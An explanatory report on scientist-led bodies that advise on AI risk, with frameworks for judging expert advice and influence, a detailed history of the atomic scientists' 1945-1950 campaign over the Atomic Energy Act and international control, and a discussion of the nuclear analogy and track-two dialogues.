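# Scientist-led advisory and public-information bodies on AI risk

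## What is a scientist-led body, and what can it do about a dangerous technology?

A scientist-led body on AI risk is an organisation that working scientists founded, or mainly direct, to advise governments, coordinate fellow researchers or inform the public about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Scientists formed similar bodies in response to earlier dangers. In 1945 physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb formed what became the Federation of American Scientists, and lobbied Congress for civilian control of atomic energy. Biologists later organised around genetic engineering, and atmospheric scientists around the ozone layer and the climate. The first such bodies in AI were a few small nonprofits, founded from 2000 onwards. Open letters and private meetings between Chinese and Western researchers followed. Since 2023 governments have also set up expert panels, including the Independent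 International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025.

Scientist-led bodies cannot give orders, unlike a regulator, which writes binding rules, inspects and fines. The United Nations states in its *FAQ* on the new panel that the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. A company's safety team often has better access to the newest models than any outsider, but it works for the firm whose product it examines, and the firm decides what to publish. General think tanks, like scientist-led bodies, are independent of the firms, but their staff come from many professions and move from subject to subject, while a scientist-led body seeks attention on the grounds that its people built the technology or study it.

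It is not always clear whether a body is scientist-led. Governments, not scientists, founded the UN panel, and one of its two co-chairs, Maria Ressa, is a journalist. This report still includes it because its expert members write the findings and the UN does not review or approve them.

### Three roles and their limits

Scientist-led bodies can inform policy by giving governments evidence or advice. One example is the UN panel's annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of governments. Scientists can also coordinate research by agreeing on how people in their field will work, as molecular biologists did in 1975 when they met at Asilomar in California and settled on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine started by veterans of the atomic bomb project, engages the public with a clock it has published since 1947,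 whose hands are closer to midnight when its experts judge catastrophe to be nearer.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts possible international tasks into two groups. The first, research and diffusion, covers safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and widening access to it. The second, rule-making and enforcement, covers setting safety standards, helping to apply them, checking compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper lists building consensus, the main work of an expert panel, as a way to spread beneficial technology and ensure safe development, but not to harmonise regulation or manage geopolitical risk.

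These marks are judgements rather than measurements, made by a group that included employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but they give a reasonable idea of the most a panel can do. It can help states agree on what the danger is, but some other institution has to get them to accept and obey a rule. Ho and colleagues expected even consensus on the danger to be hard to reach, because there was little research on advanced AI and governments would try to politicise the work.

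### Four forms of organisation

A membership association gets its standing from the number of researchers who join it. Its officers speak for the members, so they cannot go much further than the members will follow. Research and campaigning nonprofits have staff and donors instead of members. They can take a sharp position quickly, and nobody outside can overrule the board. In a closed dialogue, organisers invite a few senior people, keep the discussion confidential and perhaps publish a joint statement at the end. Diplomats call this a track-two dialogue when the participants come from rival states and have access to their governments but do not represent them. A state-chartered assessment panel is a group of experts whom governments appoint to review and report on the state of existing research.

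| Body | Form | Founder | Who appoints its members | Main role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | Membership association | AI researchers, with Stuart Russell as first president | Individuals apply to join | Coordinating researchers |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Nonprofit | Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, 2000 | Its own board and managers | Technical research at first, now mainly public warning |
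| Future of Life Institute | Nonprofit | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others, 2014 | Its own board and managers | Open letters, lobbying and grants |
| Center for AI Safety | Nonprofit | Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, 2022 | Its own board and managers | Research and public statements |
| LawZero | Nonprofit | Yoshua Bengio, 2025 | Its own board and managers | Research on safer system designs |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Closed dialogue | Senior Chinese and Western computer scientists, 2023 | The organisers invite participants | Joint positions across rival states |
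| International AI Safety Report | State-chartered panel | UK government, with other states and the EU | Governments nominate an advisory panel; the chair leads the writing | Informing policy |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | State-chartered panel | UN General Assembly, 2025 | The Secretary-General recommends, the General Assembly appoints | Informing policy |
| EU scientific panel of independent experts | State-chartered panel | The EU's AI Act | The European Commission | Advising on general-purpose models |

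Governments help choose the experts only for the bodies in the last three rows. Some people are also involved in several of the bodies, so these are not fully independent of one another. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, founded LawZero, chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and was one of Ho's co-authors.

The scientists in these bodies discuss a wide range of AI risks. Ho and colleagues describe misuse, such as help with chemical weapons, malware that threatens infrastructure, and disinformation. They also describe accidents, since engineers find it hard to build systems that act as intended in unfamiliar situations, and firms have a growing incentive to use such systems where failures have serious consequences. Their other concerns include job losses, bias, opaque decisions, unequally shared benefits, and national rivalry that discourages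 states from regulating. Several of the nonprofits concentrate on the possibility that people lose control of very capable systems. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The UN panel covers opportunities as well as harms but leaves out military uses, which is a large omission for the body with the broadest membership.

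### What an expert can do with a question

A scientist who joins any of these bodies has to decide how involved to be in the policy choice. Pielke (2012), in *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, a chapter of his book *The Honest Broker*, explains the options using the example of a visitor who asks a local where to eat. The Pure Scientist has no interest in the visitor's decision and hands over the US government's dietary guidelines. The Science Arbiter waits for factual questions and answers them, such as whether a certain restaurant opens on Mondays. The Swiss science portal naturalsciences.ch cites Switzerland's Covid-19 taskforce as an example of this role. The Issue Advocate narrows the choice, often to one restaurant, and argues for it. The Honest Broker of Policy Alternatives sets out the range of places to eat and lets the visitor choose.

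Pielke calls these ideal types and says that real behaviour only approximates one or another. The Future of Life Institute's open letters are openly issue advocacy. The UN panel is harder to classify. Its mandate to be policy-relevant without prescribing policy fits a Science Arbiter, and it would become an Honest Broker only if its members also set out governments' options and the downsides of each.

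Pielke objects to experts who hide their advocacy, not to advocacy itself. *The Honest Broker* already describes scientists who present themselves as Pure Scientists or Science Arbiters while using their scientific authority to argue for a policy. In a later restatement, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke counts this Stealth Issue Advocate as a fifth category and regards the role as the fastest way to politicise science. AI panels face this risk because several of their members also hold public positions on what governments should do. Those members act as stealth advocates only if a reader of the panel's report cannot tell where the evidence stops and the preference begins.

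### What makes advice usable

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) argue in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* that scientific advice must be salient, credible and legitimate to work, though scientists tend to assume that good science is enough. They explain these requirements with a simple model that starts with one scientist and one decision maker on opposite sides of an institutional boundary. The scientist may answer a question the decision maker never had, so the information lacks *salience*, or relevance to the choice at hand, at the right time and on the right scale. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the decision maker must judge *credibility*, which is whether the information meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. If there are more decision makers with different interests, the advice also needs *legitimacy*, which depends on whether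 each of them sees the process as unbiased, fair and attentive to their own concerns.

All three are perceptions, so one government can trust a report that another dismisses. Most ministers cannot check the science themselves, so they judge it by whose names are on the report, how it was produced, and how often the organisation has been right before.

Cash and colleagues also hold that each attribute has a threshold, and that a report that falls below any one of them will probably fail however well it does on the others. Steps that raise one attribute can lower another. Bringing officials in to choose the questions makes a report more salient, but it can reduce credibility because critics may say that politics has tainted the report. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, its organisers focused on credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants,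 and developing countries began to ask why so few of their own scientists took part.

*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003), the article that made the three terms standard, also concluded that efforts are more likely to work when they raise all three together. The 2002 paper's evidence comes from water management, crop research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries. None of those fields has companies that keep the key data secret, or great powers that treat the technology as a strategic prize, so applying the scheme to AI takes some inference. The obstacles are probably greater for AI. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues) points out that AI's impacts are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in geopolitical tensions. The measurement problem weakens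 credibility, and the tensions make it harder to find a process that every major state accepts as fair.

### Networks behind the organisations

An organisation chart misses part of how experts gain influence. The political scientist Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert networks, defined an *epistemic community* as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members share four things:

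- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem, from which they work out what policies would do;
- criteria for weighing evidence;
- a common policy enterprise, that is, a set of practices directed at the problem in the belief that people will be better off for it.

Haas says a whole profession may not meet the definition, because its members can share criteria of evidence and even a policy enterprise without sharing values and causal beliefs. AI researchers as a profession therefore do not qualify as long as they disagree about whether advanced systems could escape human control. The smaller network of people who founded and staff many of the bodies in the table plausibly qualifies.

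Haas argues that such a network can gain influence when leaders are uncertain about a technical problem. Leaders may not know what their own interests are, and they often look for help only after a crisis or shock. The experts then interpret the problem for them, including its causes, what is at stake and which policies might work. If members of the network take posts in ministries, advisory bodies and international secretariats, their view can outlast the crisis. Case studies in the same journal issue apply the idea to subjects including nuclear arms control, whaling and the ozone layer.

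Some scholars expect uncertain leaders to defer to whoever gives credible technical advice, while others expect them to take only the advice that serves their existing goals. Haas does not choose between these views. He says that politics has tended to settle the issue when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, and that even a technical decision usually involves who gains and who loses. This complicates the role of Pielke's Science Arbiter, whose factual answers may make such a decision look neutral.

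Haas also cites the sociologist Diana Crane, who found that political influence often came from the expert committee, whether or not it had ties to an international scientific association. So it may be a mistake to credit an organisation with what a few well-placed people did. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objects that most later researchers applied the concept of an epistemic community only to groups of scientists and examined single cases. A single successful case provides little evidence of how often such networks fail.

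### Testing a claim of influence

Influence here means a change in a decision, a law, research practice or public opinion that would not have happened without the body. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, define it more narrowly for treaty talks, where a group must intentionally pass on information that alters negotiators' behaviour. Both definitions require the group to have caused a change, but researchers have often treated a group's access, activities or resources as if they were influence, as Andresen and Gulbrandsen observe of work on environmental groups.

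It helps to keep four outcomes apart, because a body can achieve one and miss the rest.

- **Access.** A scientist meets a minister or testifies to a committee. The comparison is with whom the minister would have heard otherwise, and whether that person would have said much the same.
- **Agenda.** Officials take up a problem. Perhaps they would have done so anyway, after an accident or a run of news stories.
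- **Legal text.** A bill contains wording that the body proposed. Earlier drafts and the proposals of other groups show whether the wording was already there.
- **Behaviour.** Companies, researchers or states act differently. The thing to check is what they did before the law or pledge, and what others whom it does not cover are doing now.

A minister who has already decided to license AI developers might then invite a famous scientist known to favour licensing to testify. If the bill passes, the scientist's nonprofit may report a success to its donors, since it had access and got the law it wanted. But the minister's decision led to the consultation, so the consultation cannot have caused the decision.

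Writing an assessment for officials does not guarantee that they will pay attention to it. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was written for the parties to the UN's biodiversity convention. According to Cash and colleagues, the parties had little interest in the questions its scientists asked and largely ignored it.

Researchers can also underestimate a group's influence. Dür (2008) notes in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* that a group that appears to have lost may have prevented a worse outcome by counteracting its opponents' lobbying. A group that shaped a proposal before officials published it has no reason to lobby later, so a researcher who looks only at the later stage will see no influence. This problem is hardest to overcome with closed dialogues, because the participants keep no public record and evidence may be missing only because the talks were private.

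Dür compares three ways of measuring influence, each with a weakness. *Process-tracing* follows the chain of events from a group's wishes to the outcome. It can test rival explanations, but relies heavily on interviews with people who have reasons to slant their accounts. *Attributed influence* comes from surveys that ask groups or observers who mattered. Groups may exaggerate their influence to impress their members, or play it down to avoid rousing opponents. In EU trade policy, nongovernmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained that the other side had the influence. *Preference attainment* measures the distance between what a group wanted and what it got. This makes a lucky group look powerful unless the researcher controls for everything else that favoured the same outcome. Dür recommends combining methods, and thinks researchers should not exaggerate the difficulty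 of measuring influence.

Haas asks researchers to compare countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and the years before their activity with the years during and after it. He also asks them to identify the credible alternatives that the experts' influence ruled out. This standard is hard to meet for AI because the laws are few and recent, and the same scientists have addressed many governments at once, which leaves few countries without their involvement to compare. Drafts of bills, dated correspondence and opponents' testimony are often the best substitutes. A claim that rests only on a body's own account of its success deserves the least weight.

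## How did the atomic scientists win a law in 1946 and lose their influence by 1950?

The atomic scientists' campaign is a good case for testing claims of influence because its participants left successive drafts of bills, dated letters and testimony from both sides. The two main histories are Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), which follows the scientists almost day by day, and Jessica Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999), which adds FBI files that became available later. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding 2004), an undergraduate history thesis, compares the two and adds letters from the papers of the chemist Linus Pauling.

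### Advice from inside the project

The scientists began with private advice. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, in the hope of preventing a postwar arms race. Bohr had about as much access as a scientist can get, but that September the two leaders signed a memorandum that dismissed the idea.

The next attempt came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the American bomb programme known as the Manhattan Project. On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the physicist Arthur Compton brought the news to Chicago, and a group led by the physicist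 James Franck soon formed to study the question.

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) claimed no authority on national or international policy. They said they wrote as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind. They argued, mostly on strategic grounds, that the United States could not keep a monopoly on the bomb. Soviet physicists understood the basic science and could retrace the American steps within a few years, and the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land, so it probably had uranium. Only an agreement between states would protect American cities, and a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries distrust any American proposal for one. The group recommended first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

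Franck and colleagues also addressed readers who thought agreement was hopeless. They argued that even if an arms race was inevitable, the United States would gain by delaying the first use of the bomb, because that use would start the race while the country was still building up its lead. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome that lead. This was a good forecast, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

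It had little effect in 1945. The Interim Committee already had advice from four senior scientists, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Compton. On June 16 this Science Panel (1945) recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before it was used. But the panel also accepted an obligation to use the bomb to save American lives, so officials who wanted to use it could do so without overruling their scientific advisers.

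Leo Szilard, a physicist on Franck's committee, then tried to reach Truman directly. His July 3 draft, quoted in Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, asked the President to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. The milder July 17 version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people signed it, including Szilard, and twenty of them were junior chemists, junior physicists or research assistants. Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*. Project officials did take note of it. Two later lists in the same government file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them left their jobs. Gene Dannen,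 who transcribed the petition, infers that someone drew up the lists to retaliate.

### The fight over the May-Johnson bill

After Hiroshima, scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other sites formed associations. The War Department asked them to keep quiet, and they did for two months. On October 3, 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the department's bill for controlling atomic energy in Congress.

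The bill set up a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy. The commission would hold all ores, plants, patents and technical information, have full power over all research involving fission, and be able to make secret whatever it wished. Accounts of the penalties differ widely. Drueding gives ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaking the security rules, and thirty years and $300,000 for passing on information with intent to endanger the country. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021), a short history for the American Physical Society, gives a maximum of about ten years and $10,000.

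Drueding finds that the bill's omissions alarmed the scientists more than its penalties. They had spent the weeks since the war discussing international control, which the bill did not allow for. It also offered little on peaceful uses. Howard Curtis of the Oak Ridge association said that a scientist abroad who read it would conclude that the Americans were getting ready to bomb his country.

May allowed one day of hearings, on October 9. The main witnesses, including General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science administrator, all supported the bill. Szilard brought copies of the bill to Chicago at about the same time, and the association there met that evening. Two days later Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram endorsing the bill. Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist who was visiting Chicago, wrote home that his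 confidence in these leaders was shaken, and guessed that they had never had a chance to see the bill's text.

Los Alamos was the slowest to join the opposition, which Drueding traces to wartime working conditions. Oppenheimer had let his scientists discuss their findings with one another, and they trusted him when he promised to improve the bill. Chicago and Oak Ridge had worked under rules that kept each group from knowing what the others were doing, and people there expected the Army to continue such restrictions. But the Army had also made their campaign easier because, as Garisto points out, it had gathered researchers at a few large sites that could now reach one another by telephone and telegram. Some scientists had also learned to organise in the 1930s, when the American Association of Scientific Workers came close to being a trade union. *Notes on the Politics of American Science*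 (1978) praises Smith's treatment of the campaign but argues that it needs this prewar background.

Protests led to a second day of hearings on October 18. Szilard and Anderson attacked the bill, and Compton, who had not signed the telegram, objected to its security provisions. Oppenheimer supported it with an amendment to protect research. By the end of the month, the four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington, where they would meet senators three times a week. Delegates had also founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists.

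The scientists' organization had a small office and one secretary, but much larger groups supported it. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, among the scientists' backers. Letters against the bill reached Congress from all over the country. The House committee softened the text in late October, and John Snyder, who ran the government office overseeing the return to a peacetime economy, gave Truman a critical analysis of the bill. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November, and the Senate never took up the bill.

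### McMahon's bill and what Congress did to it

Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, chaired a special Senate committee on atomic energy. He took on the physicist Edward Condon as scientific adviser, and scientists taught the senators nuclear physics. The bill McMahon introduced on December 20 resolved every objection the associations had raised against May-Johnson. On January 31, 1946, Truman backed the bill's civilian commission in a letter that made front pages across the country.

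On February 16, news broke that Canada had arrested 22 people on charges of passing information to the Soviet Union. Letters supporting McMahon's bill nearly stopped. Groves complained of loose talk by "irresponsible scientists". In March Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed an amendment creating a military committee with the right to look into all matters before the commission. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington to try to change it. He met General Eisenhower, then the Army's Chief of Staff, who liked the idea of limiting military power over atomic energy. With Eisenhower's support, Hogness and Vandenberg reworded the amendment so that it covered only military applications. None of the associations formally approved the new wording, and some thought Hogness could have got more, but they did not fight it.

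In April the senators tightened the rules on secrecy. The Federation's leaders tolerated the changes to get the bill passed quickly. The Senate approved it on June 1. The House added 71 amendments before passing it by 265 votes to 79. A joint committee then removed some of the provisions the scientists feared most, including military membership on the commission. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946.

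| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon's bill, December 1945 | Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Part-time commission, full-time administrator and deputy | Full-time civilian commission | Full-time civilian commission |
| Military role | Officers may hold the top posts | No formal role | Liaison committee from the War and Navy Departments |
| Scientific information | Secret whenever the commission wishes | Open unless the commission restricts it | Restricted until the commission releases it |
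| Heaviest penalty | 30 years and $300,000, by Drueding's account | No more than under the Espionage Act | Death |
| International control | No provision | A later treaty overrides the law | Room for a later treaty |

### How much of the law was theirs?

The two bills differed less than popular accounts of a civilian victory over soldiers suggest. Truman had recommended May-Johnson to Congress as a measure for more civilian control, and Drueding, who sympathises with the scientists, writes that the bill was no overt grab for power by the military. It allowed officers in the top posts but did not require them. The final Act still let the President order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The scientists gained a guarantee that civilians would run the commission, whereas May-Johnson had left that decision to whoever made the appointments.

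The scientists lost much of what they had asked for on secrecy. In April 1946 senators changed the title of the McMahon bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and reversed its presumption, making atomic information secret by default. The final text also gave the FBI wide powers. The National WWII Museum credits the scientists with relaxing the restrictions on sharing nuclear knowledge, which is true of the bill McMahon introduced but hard to reconcile with the Act. A physicist who had joined the campaign in October 1945 mainly to return to open research would have had mixed feelings about the result.

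The scientists' strongest claim to influence is the defeat of the May-Johnson bill. The committee chairman had closed the hearings but reopened them after the scientists protested. His committee softened the bill over the following weeks, and the President changed his mind. It is hard to see who else would have raised the alarm in time, since the War Department wanted a quick vote and the best-known physicists had endorsed the text. The scientists also had some luck, because the War Department had sent the bill to Congress without first clearing it with the Bureau of the Budget or other departments, which gave officials elsewhere their own reasons to object. Snyder could make the case to Truman from inside the administration, which no visiting physicist could do.

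McMahon's bill is more direct evidence of the scientists' influence, since its provisions match their objections point by point and Condon was advising the committee. But by March the campaign depended on powerful people who happened to agree with it. With Eisenhower's help, the scientists got Vandenberg to give way after public support had fallen off.

### Who joined, and who paid

Harrison Davies, a biochemist who spoke for the Federation at the Senate hearings, claimed strong support from more than 1,500 Manhattan Project scientists and engineers and thousands of others. Most were young. Of the 23 delegates at the Washington office in November 1945, only six were 35 or older. A few famous scientists took part, such as Szilard and the Nobel laureate Harold Urey, but most wartime leaders stayed out. Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Fermi, Compton and James Conant already had influence in government.

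Several of these men objected to how the campaigners spoke as well as to what they wanted. Compton recommended that anyone commenting on politics do so as a citizen, not as a scientist, and he complained to his brother that "our scientific boys" had confused the issue. Two hundred supporters of May-Johnson in the Los Angeles area, including Oppenheimer, signed an open letter as "private citizens". The split weakened the campaign's credibility somewhat, because Congress could hear eminent physicists on both sides. It probably also left the younger scientists freer, since they had no advisory committee seats to lose.

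The Federation was short of money from the start. It spent $23,368 between January and August 1946, and by September it owed $10,000. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, a separate body chaired by Albert Einstein, raised nearly $100,000 with its first appeal in May 1946, but it was tax-exempt and could not pay for lobbying. Some leaders wanted the Federation to seek tax-exempt status too. The member associations refused, because the Federation would have had to stop lobbying for particular laws and give both sides of every question in its educational work. Instead, the Federation set up another educational group with $13,600 from Einstein's committee. The movement's best fundraisers could therefore pay for pamphlets and teacher training, while the office that had helped to defeat the May-Johnson bill was in debt.

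### No lever on the United Nations

Most of the scientists cared less about the domestic law than about creating an international authority to control atomic energy before other countries built bombs, and they put most of their public effort into that goal. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, later known for its Doomsday Clock, began in December 1945 as the newsletter of the Chicago association and had a circulation of about 16,000 by the end of its first year. The National Committee on Atomic Information, which the Federation set up with eleven civic groups, had sold 30,000 copies of one leaflet by June 1946. Its message was that there could be no secret and no defence, and that world control was necessary.

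The atomic scientists' best-known publication was *One World or None*, a paperback of essays that came out in March 1946, cost a dollar and sold nearly 100,000 copies. Philip Morrison, who had seen the ruins of Hiroshima, described what the same bomb would do to New York. Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that any industrialised country could build one in about six years. Other contributors explained chain reactions, the prospects for power stations and several plans for inspection. In the closing chapter, the Federation asked readers to discuss the book with friends, stay informed and write to Congress.

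That was sensible advice for passing an American law, but it had little to do with persuading Stalin. The book was written on the assumption that people who learned the facts of atomic energy would reach the same conclusions as the physicists. Elmer Davis, the journalist who had run the wartime Office of War Information, reviewed it and complained of the scientists' "terrifying unawareness of politics". Drueding reads this as an attempt to deny scientists any say outside their field, and Davis offered no solution of his own. But he was right on this point, because nobody in the movement had a way to influence a Soviet government that did not answer to voters. The Pugwash conferences, regular private meetings between scientists from the two sides, did not begin until 1957.

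The scientists had some part in the American proposal. They had started to study how inspectors could detect secret bomb production, and a War Department committee that included several of them took over this work in January 1946. Oppenheimer dominated the board that wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the State Department. Under the report's plan, an international authority would have controlled everything from mines to power plants. The plan relied partly on "denaturing", which meant adding contaminants to nuclear fuel to make it useless in a bomb. The data were shaky and many scientists doubted the method, but the movement promoted the report enthusiastically.

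The day before the board's report reached the State Department, Truman and his Secretary of State chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations. Oppenheimer told the Federation's chairman, William Higinbotham, that they were lost. Baruch insisted that no state be able to veto enforcement of the agreement, which the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, would not accept. Gromyko proposed that states promise to give up nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. The scientists disliked Baruch's changes to the report but kept quiet about him in public. They left the manoeuvring to Oppenheimer, who could not change Baruch's mind.

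In September 1946 a United Nations committee of scientists, including a Soviet member, found no technical barrier to effective control of atomic energy. The committee expressly did not consider whether control was politically possible. Baruch later recalled this as almost the last time the Soviet delegation agreed with the American one. In Pielke's terms, the committee acted as a Science Arbiter by settling the only part of the dispute that technical knowledge could settle. By March 1947 the associations had almost given up hope, and a year later the negotiators formally declared a deadlock.

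### Why the movement collapsed

The deadlock left the scientists without the goal that had united them. Some now wanted a world government, while others still trusted the United Nations. Urey began to consider an alliance of states against totalitarianism. Edward Teller, a physicist outside the movement, argued that if control could not be achieved, scientists had a duty to keep the country ready for war. In April 1948 only eight of the Emergency Committee's twelve members signed a statement that merely called for more education and continued faith in the United Nations. The committee's fundraiser, Harold Oram, reported that at least 15,000 Americans had donated, but he thought a committee that could not agree on what it wanted could no longer raise money effectively. It stopped its appeals in June. The educational group that had depended on its money closed, and the *Bulletin* survived on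 a final grant and support from its readers.

Suspicion of communists had started to do damage well before that. In July 1946 Representative J. Parnell Thomas tried to stop McMahon's bill by reading to the House a report on "subversive" scientists at Oak Ridge. Higinbotham was alarmed and began watching his own organisation for signs of the communist party line. According to an informer's report that Wang found in the FBI's files, someone from the Federation met the Attorney General on July 26 and said communists were trying to take it over. Wang believes Higinbotham was one of two who went. Two days later Daniel Melcher, who directed the National Committee on Atomic Information, lost his job, officially because the committee needed a better-known director. Thirteen of his fourteen staff resigned, and Condon left the Emergency Committee within days, taking care not to criticise anyone.

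Condon was the next target. After the Republicans won the House in 1946, Thomas became chairman of the House Committee on Un-American Activities. In March 1948 the committee called Condon, by then head of the National Bureau of Standards, "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". It had no evidence of wrongdoing. The Federation, the American Physical Society and other scientific bodies defended him, and the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him in July, but he was still under suspicion when he left government and, later, industry.

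Less famous people had fewer defenders. Truman had ordered loyalty checks on all federal employees in March 1947, and much work in physics now required a security clearance. The physicists John and Hildred Blewett waited seven months to start work at Brookhaven National Laboratory before officials refused them clearance and restricted them to unclassified projects. In January 1950 the computer pioneer John Mauchly lost his clearance because someone claimed to have seen his name on a petition for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress had made law in 1946.

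The scientists also became more careful about what they said. In May 1948 four members of the Federation's educational offshoot proposed sorting its public statements into scientific facts, disputed matters and individual opinions, and dissociating the organisation from everything except the facts. By 1949 some scientists were declining to comment on science policy, saying it lay outside their competence. Clear labels guard against what Pielke calls stealth advocacy, so Drueding seems too harsh in treating the proposal as a surrender. But an organisation that would stand behind only agreed facts could no longer campaign for anything.

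Historians disagree about which cause mattered most. According to Drueding, Smith stresses the stalemate at the United Nations, a growing sense that people could live with the Cold War, and the appointment of many scientists as government advisers, which let them "call the tune" from inside. Smith had seen the movement up close as an assistant editor of the *Bulletin*, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Drueding challenges her account with FBI records cited by Wang, which show a degree of surveillance and fear that Smith largely leaves out. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Early FAS and the FBI*, the bureau kept "quite a stack of folders" on the young organisation.

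The order of events supports Smith's explanation of why the campaign stopped. The Federation was in debt by September 1946, and its members had mostly lost hope of international control by the spring of 1947, before the loyalty programme had had time to take effect. Oram blamed disagreement, not fear, for the end of the Emergency Committee. The attack on Condon brought people together for a time, and a dinner in his honour drew many donations. Wang's evidence is more helpful in explaining why no new campaign followed. By 1950 a young physicist could lose a career for signing a petition. People who decided not to sign left no trace in the archives, so the documents probably understate the effect of that risk.

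By 1950 the atomic scientists' movement had lost more influence than scientists in general. Scientists appointed as government advisers kept their place in Washington, although the dispute over the hydrogen bomb and the hearing that ended Oppenheimer's security clearance soon showed how insecure that place was.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Writers on AI often refer to these years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear technology. Critics of the analogy say the two technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are one class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI software is harder to detect than uranium, it changes quickly, and private companies lead its development. After Hiroshima almost nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do, whereas experts still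 disagree about the risks of AI.

The atomic scientists had advantages that AI researchers lack. The physicists of 1945 had built a weapon that everyone had seen used, and the government that had employed them needed their help to understand it. They could also focus on a single bill in a single legislature. AI researchers warn mostly about systems that do not exist yet, and AI companies have their own experts to send to Congress.

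Hatz accepts the differences but thinks the comparison is useful, partly because we can learn from a policy that worked for uranium but would fail for software. Many of the reviewed authors, for instance, doubt that an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could monitor AI. Some propose tracking advanced computer chips instead, as inspectors track nuclear material. That analogy is also limited, because chips are not radioactive and someone who copies a finished model no longer needs the chips that trained it. Hatz also thinks the comparison widens the range of proposals that people take seriously, since between 1944 and 1951 governments discussed giving up national control of a weapon, an idea that would normally have sounded absurd.

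The failure of Baruch's plan is the episode most relevant to AI diplomacy, and scholars explain it differently. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that AI rivals would reject a similar offer. Zaidi and Dafoe list more causes, including Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. If they are right, a fairer plan might have failed too.

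Hatz's method probably makes the literature look more favourable to the analogy than it is. The review excluded works that did not examine a nuclear case closely or made no recommendations for AI, so an author who studied the history and found nothing to recommend would not be among the 43. The reviewed works also concentrate on treaties, strategy and regulators, and contain much less about how scientists organised. Grace's study of Szilard is an exception. Grace examines his prewar efforts to persuade fellow physicists to keep fission research secret, and finds that they had at best limited or ambiguous success. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves warn that the early attempt to control the bomb is a single case.

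## Can private meetings between scientists of rival states change policy?

The atomic scientists of 1946 could write to senators but had no way to reach Stalin's ministers. Track-two dialogues are meant to get round this problem by having scientists talk to colleagues in the rival state. They often start with technical questions, such as whether a radar can tell a warhead from a decoy, because they share the vocabulary and can check each other's reasoning. Because the talks are unofficial and confidential, participants can admit doubts about official policy. If they change their minds, they can make the case at home to ministers or advisers who would distrust it from a foreigner. Diplomats call the talks track 1.5 when officials join in.

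In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani distinguishes two ways such talks might make war less likely. They may give governments new policy ideas, or they may build enough trust for rivals to make concessions. Both explanations are hard to test because governments that already want an agreement are probably more willing to let their scientists travel. Talks and improved relations can therefore occur together without either causing the other.

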